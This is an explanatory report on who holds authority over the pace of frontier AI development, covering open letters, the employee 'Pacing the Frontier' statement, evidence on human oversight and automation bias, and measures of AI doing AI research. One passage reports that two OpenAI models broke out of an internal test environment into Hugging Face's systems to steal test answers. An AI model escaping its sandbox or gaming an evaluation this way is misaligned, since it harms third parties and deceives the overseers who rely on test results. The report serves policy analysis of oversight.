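# Who Decides How Fast Advanced AI Is Developed: Human Oversight and Authority over Its Pace

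## What does it mean to decide the pace of AI development?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most advanced AI models gain new capabilities. People in the field call these models frontier AI, a term that includes models a company has built but not released. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States. For most of the field's history, the pace depended on how much money and computing power developers could obtain and how quickly their researchers could work. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and during 2026 company leaders, governments and critics began to argue publicly about whether people can still set the pace and which people should.

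Deciding the pace of AI development requires decision authority, which is the effective power to start, slow, stop or redirect development, along with the information and time to use that power. Human oversight is narrower and means that people watch what AI systems do, judge it and can intervene. A safety team may watch a model closely and still have no say over its launch date, which managers may have chosen with a rival's launch in mind.

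### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers start with pretraining, in which they show the network enormous quantities of text, computer code and images, have it predict the next fragment of a passage, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to make the right answers more likely. A large run keeps tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, so someone has to give approval at least twice before it starts, once for the data centre and once for the run itself. Stopping midway is technically easy because engineers save copies of the weights along the way and can resume from the last one, though a halt leaves chips idle and loses time.

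The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or proving a theorem, and an automatic check, a person or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who attributes most of the new capabilities of mid-2026 to more training of this kind, on chips the companies already owned. If Hammond is right, a "stop" that covered only giant pretraining runs would still allow the kind of training that produced much of the recent progress.

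The developer's own staff usually work with a model before the public sees it. This internal deployment directly affects the pace of development, since a model that writes code and runs experiments helps to build its successor. It also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said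 the breach had also forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By the summer of 2026, the US government had intervened in the release of AI models, the stage of development that outsiders see. Nolan writes that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials had found abilities in it similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. These orders delayed the use of finished models, which is a separate decision from whether to train the next one.

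Some companies have also written down in advance when they would stop. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, holding them to such promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling up its models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 Meta had said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate, and OpenAI had made a similar promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by the time of the letter, these three companies and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers for a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

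### Speed, spread and permission

People who argue about "slowing AI" often mean different things by it. The pace of development is how fast the best models improve, which is separate from how widely people use existing models. If all frontier training stopped tomorrow, hospitals and law firms could go on adopting today's systems for years. Development can also continue without wider use. If a company withheld its strongest model from customers but used it at full speed on its own research, AI would seem to outsiders to have slowed down.

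The dispute over open weights concerns a further question, which is who may build, hold or modify advanced models. A developer that releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published a letter defending the practice, which eventually carried 235 company signatures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that OpenAI signed it later. Anthropic did not sign. It responded three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but it stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic were both backing a statement about pace. OpenAI's two positions are consistent, since a person can want current models to be widely available and still want more advanced ones to arrive more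 slowly. But the two goals are hard to pursue together in practice, because nobody can recall published weights and anyone who holds them can continue training the model.

Most of the recent worry about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Hammond describes current practice as a weak form, with software engineering partly automated, and expects a difference in kind once AI handles the whole cycle, from generating training data to designing new architectures and evaluating the results. Self-improvement would be "full" when people no longer contributed much. The worry is also about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system may behave well until it gains more autonomy or ability. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable,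 told Nolan that self-improvement and alignment "go hand in hand" and that it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to a system that is not clearly aligned.

### From a pause to pacing

The question first reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to work on shared safety protocols. The letter cited OpenAI's remark that the most advanced efforts might one day need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and argued that this time had already come.

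The open letter asked for less than much of the reaction to it suggested. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would cover the training of models larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. After six months, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", though it credited the letter with making it respectable to voice deep fears about AI. The letter specified a threshold and a duration, but it could not give developers a way to check that their rivals had stopped or a reason to stop first.

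In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any change in the pace of AI development, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 22, 2025, set no fixed time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures,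 and its first signers were an unusual mix: the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The prohibition would not cover AI tools for medicine or energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, it would still halt the development of superintelligence for as long as either condition went unmet.

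### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

By the summer of 2026, appeals for a way to slow AI development were coming from inside the companies. Anthropic called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 28, a week after the Hugging Face breach became public, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise. The signers warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance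 tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement asks for the ability to slow down, but does not ask any company to do so now. It uses "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting the rate of capability gains so that safety work and public decisions can keep up, while development continues. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training or research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the statement, said that he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would bring progress down to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On that reading, the slowdown is relative to the acceleration the signers expect from automated research, so they could get everything they want while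 AI improved faster than it does now.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day holds 1,134 entries, almost a quarter of them anonymous. By August 2 there were 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), passes on a calculation by Andrew Trask, who set the signers on the first evening against headcounts from LinkedIn:

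| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough. The true share at DeepMind is probably lower, because the Google signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, while the headcount of about 10,000 can only cover a fraction of Google. Not signing does not necessarily mean opposition, since many employees may not have seen the statement by that evening. The signing rate was much higher at Anthropic than at the other two companies. The overall rate was about 4%, and Mowshowitz says it was much higher among the best-known names.

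OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up model development so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement.

People who signed the same sentence disagreed considerably. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted several personal comments from signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks having a plan is better than responding to a crisis in a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl.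 Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the statement as progress but criticised it clause by clause. It opens with only the concession that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares says expert estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation range from 2–20% to 90% or higher, and that officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed in that way. He also objects to the promise of "security measures" and stronger "oversight", which he expects to be futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. He would have used the statement to ask for the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

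Mowshowitz agrees with Soares about the danger but defends the vague wording. He argues that it was deliberate, and that many people would not have signed a text that said "stop". That is plausible, given comments like Sawyer's, but it means the signatures are limited evidence. They show that more than a thousand insiders want a brake to exist, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is or when they would use the brake.

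Opponents objected to the idea of a mechanism for slowing AI development. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger, although his own chief scientist had signed the petition. Others quoted in the article suspected that leading companies feared losing the AI race and were using regulation to change its rules.

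The companies soon went further than the statement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace for their models on September 12. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits on the same day. Suspicion about the companies' motives also persisted. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

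## When do people have real authority over AI development, and when only formal authority?

People have real authority over AI development when their judgement can change its course. Someone a company names to approve every training run, or an official with the legal right to stop one, has only formal authority if they have little effect on what happens. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference because someone signs the approval in both cases.

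### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners ran into the same difficulty in the 2010s over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that control requires more than a person's presence in the process. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but has neither the information nor the options to control the outcome.

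Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to changes in the relevant human reasons and facts. One of their examples of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. They imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but nobody is in control because no one person meets both requirements of tracing.

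The account also applies to the pace of AI development if we treat the whole development process as the "system", including researchers, managers and the models that help them. Tracking then depends on whether the pace would fall if there were good evidence of danger. A developer that times its models to match a rival's launches might leave enough time for safety work for years. The developer would still resemble the snow detector, because its schedule would not change if the safety work needed more time. Tracing fails where the researchers who understand a model leave the schedule to managers who do not understand it.

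On this account, people can exercise control through design, training and rules that they set in advance. They could therefore have authority over the pace of AI development without reviewing or approving every experiment.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the idea. The European Commission's *Article 14* obliges companies that supply high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier must enable an overseer to do five things:

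- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

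Article 14 applies to systems in use, so it does not govern a decision to train the next model. It also enables oversight without ensuring that it happens. The supplier has to make the overseer aware of automation bias, but the organisation that uses the system shapes the overseer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer should have to decide, or address the consequences they might face for pressing the stop button.

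### How well oversight works in practice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token signature. Officials with discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants. "Meaningful" oversight commonly includes explanations of how an algorithm works, but these can make people trust its wrong answers more.

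Green also argues that an overseer can be blamed for other people's decisions. Detroit police arrested a man based on a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the vendors and the department's leaders had chosen to deploy an unreliable system.

The effect can be large in controlled experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so the results measure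 how people respond to advice they have learned to trust, not error rates in hospitals.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. All the physicians had roughly the awareness that Article 14 calls for, but the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

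In a much larger experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one built to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the system's design helped applicants more than the professionals' vigilance did.

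Supervising coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, is the task closest to AI development itself. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

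Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic's data on real users may be more informative. These users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to exercise more judgement over a few large choices than over many small ones. This is mildly encouraging for human authority over the pace of development, since approving a training run is a large choice.

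Some research finds much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The choice of participants and tasks probably explains part of the earlier results, but it does not fit well with the results for the Pakistani physicians or the European bankers, who were professionals making the kind of judgements they make at work.

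*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change the answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The researchers think military training may explain the difference between the groups, but they could not prove it, partly because they surveyed the public three years before the cadets. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though some people may simply have felt sure of their first answer.

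Better tools help in some cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the Pakistani trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave some of 72 physicians a reminder of ChatGPT's measured accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other AI models, so the improvement depended partly on more AI. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for people who check an agent's work. Users found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that oversight is working.

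All of these experiments concern people who check individual outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research in the field either uses artificial checking tasks or is theoretical. Applying the results to executives and regulators who decide whether to slow a laboratory is an inference, but it seems reasonable because they also depend on summaries that other people, and increasingly AI systems, prepare for them.

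### Six conditions for authority over the pace

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the causal power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions suit a person watching a machine, but they need some adjustment for someone deciding the pace of a whole field, who works through institutions and against commercial deadlines.

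Such a person needs information about what the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, can do and how quickly they are improving. The person must also be able to interpret it. An official may receive a thousand pages of test results and have nobody on staff who understands them. The information also has to arrive early enough to be examined before the decision takes effect. The testers who approved a dangerous command after 50 requests had the right text on the screen but had stopped reading it closely.

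A person has real power to stop AI development only if their order takes effect and covers the activity that matters, which may be reinforcement learning as much as pretraining. They must also be able to bear the consequences of stopping. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a little extra work discourages people from intervening, the prospect of losing a market worth billions is likely to as well.

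Accountability, the last condition, means that an identifiable person must answer for the decision to people who can impose consequences. It depends on the other five conditions. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, with some justification. Holding such people responsible is unfair and unlikely to prevent another crash.

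Real authority does not require good intentions. A person who meets all six conditions and still chooses recklessly has real authority and is misusing it. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, but being strong on one rarely makes up for lacking another, as the following four cases show.

### Four people who might seem to be in charge

| | Information | Understanding | Time | Power to stop | Bearable cost | Accountability |
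|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who approves everything | Yes | Varies | No | One step only | Usually | Takes the blame |
| Chief executive who would lose the lead | Yes | Yes, with staff | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly to board and investors |
| Regulator with legal power and no data | No | Limited | Varies | Yes | Usually | To government and courts |
| Public consulted after the fact | Late | Varies | No | No | Varies | None for the decision |

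An engineer might review hundreds of changes that an AI agent makes to a company's training software and approve them all. That record does not prove negligence, because all the changes may have been sound. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing the reviewer directly by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. A company could test its senior safety committee in the same way, with a fictitious launch proposal that ought to be rejected. Faster development makes the reviewer's position worse, but the reviewer's authority is limited at any pace, because a person who can only refuse individual changes has no say over how many arrive or what they are for.

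Whether the chief executive has real authority is harder to judge. There is some reason to say that the executive has it and simply prefers to stay ahead. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, excuses people who act under coercive threats, but losing a commercial lead is hardly a threat of that kind. An executive who continues therefore remains answerable for doing so. But the process as a whole can still fail the tracking condition. If every executive would continue whatever the safety tests showed, because a rival would otherwise take the lead, then the tests do not influence the pace. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach suggests that executives can stop briefly, but they might not be able to stop for a year.

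A regulator with legal power and no data can order a halt but cannot tell when one is needed, so it must rely on what developers choose to disclose or wait for an accident. It also cannot make its orders precise without knowing which internal models exist and what work they do. It can block a product launch, for example, while the research that sets the pace continues. An order to stop everything would cover that research, but the regulator will find the order hard to defend in court or in parliament if it cannot show why it is needed. Better access to the companies would help this regulator more than a stronger statute.

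By the time someone asks members of the public, they may understand the issues well, but the money is already spent and the model is running. They can still punish a government at the next election, which may influence later decisions but does not give them authority over the earlier one. To address this problem with government algorithms, Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it wants an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight of it works. The agency could not adopt the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case. A similar rule for frontier AI would need to apply before training, or at least before a developer uses a model in its own research.

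### Whether people decide, and which people should

A chief executive with full information, plenty of time and no serious rivals could meet all six conditions. A human would then decide the pace of AI development, though many other people would object. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this. Their tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. They give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, in an attack that is unlawful but fully under control.

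Arguments about AI often conflate the question of whether any person decides with the question of which people do. A warning that automated research could move too fast for anyone to control is about the first, while Zuckerberg's complaint about centralised control is about the second. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. The quickest way to make sure that somebody can stop a training run is to give a few people a great deal of power, while wide consultation may take longer than the decision allows. The order of the questions also matters, because a vote on the pace achieves little if no institution can carry out the result.

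### Has anyone ever controlled the pace of a technology?

Some people think the whole discussion is pointless because they believe technology sets its own course. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, argued in "The future of AI is already written" that innovation only looks like a series of choices, and that technologies appear once the conditions for them exist. Simultaneous inventions lend this some support. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. Even if Mechanize is right about which technologies will be developed, it does not follow that people have no influence over how fast. The company acknowledges in its essay that efforts to steer technology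 can delay it, which is what advocates of pacing want.

People have also slowed research deliberately. In July 1974, leading American biologists headed by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Scientists generally complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety principles in February 1975. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules requiring stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held up the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the city agreed. Federal officials relaxed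 their rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

Most of the six conditions held. The scientists who called for restraint understood the work, and they acted before an accident. The government paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants. A laboratory that waited lost some months and perhaps a publication. AI developers, by contrast, have private capital, products already on sale and data centres that lose money when idle.

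Human cloning shows that restraint can last. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, and many countries later outlawed it. Nearly three decades later there is no confirmed birth of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. However, few people wanted to clone humans. The procedure was dangerous and wasteful, most of the public found the idea repellent, and a country that abstained gave up no income or military strength. Governments could also prohibit the birth of cloned children while allowing some laboratories to clone embryos for research. Frontier AI is harder to restrict selectively, because the same general abilities make a model useful for medicine, for cyberattacks and for building its successor.

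Neither case is a full precedent for pacing. Biologists stopped some experiments and resumed them under rules, and legislators banned one use of a technique. Advocates of pacing want to keep an entire field moving at a chosen speed, which requires judging its speed much more often.

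## How much of AI development do people still steer?

At the leading companies, AI systems now write most of the code for the next model and run many of the experiments used to develop it. People still pick most of the problems and judge most of the results. Estimates of how much work AI has taken over from people vary widely, mainly because some are based on lines of code, some on decisions and others on how fast the resulting models improve.

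### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

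Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because more lines of code do not necessarily mean more useful work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, still thinks the figure is informative. If engineers once spent half their time coding and could merge nothing without the other half of their work, even instant coding would only have doubled their output of code. Since output rose eightfold, Kwa argues that coding agents plausibly make each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. One reader objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

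Surveys give smaller multiples, but they also have problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expects the real gain was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI made participants' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for using a small sample and coarse questions, and for counting one missing answer as a "no".

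According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because Claude may write every line of a change after an engineer has described the problem, rejected a first attempt and suggested a better approach. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much people steer.

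### Who chooses the experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research task of speeding up, as much as possible, a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs will not speed up nearly as much, but the comparison between models is fair.

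In a more open-ended project, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, though their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

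Models' ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion against the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models have become good at avoiding a researcher's mistakes, but they are still well short of choosing better than the researcher overall. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* said that Mythos had better research taste than any earlier model but was still "not as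 good as your average researcher", adding that this might mean the average at Anthropic.

METR's tests show a similar gap between carrying out a task and judging what is worth doing. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising about tenfold a year. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so someone has to notice the failures.

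The same update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

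### What Anthropic proposes to measure

Counts of code and test scores do not show who makes decisions inside a company. In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, Anthropic proposed measures that every leading developer could publish. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee agents and can intervene in their actions, and how the company divides its computing power among uses.

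The first measure separates work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the difference is who makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). This figure comes closer to measuring who steers development than the 80% figure for code does, but it still depends on how Anthropic classifies each piece of work. AI's share of the work may also differ from its share of influence over the next model, since one decision to change the training method may matter more than hundreds of repairs.

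Oversight needs its own measure because an agent may pass work to dozens of others, making it harder for a person to follow what they all do. Outsiders can check computing power more easily than most other inputs to research, and changes in its use can show where a company is concentrating its effort. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures and report incidents. These are independent assessors who work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff.

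### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether AI has made the models themselves improve faster. METR studied that question at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

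METR published the results on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

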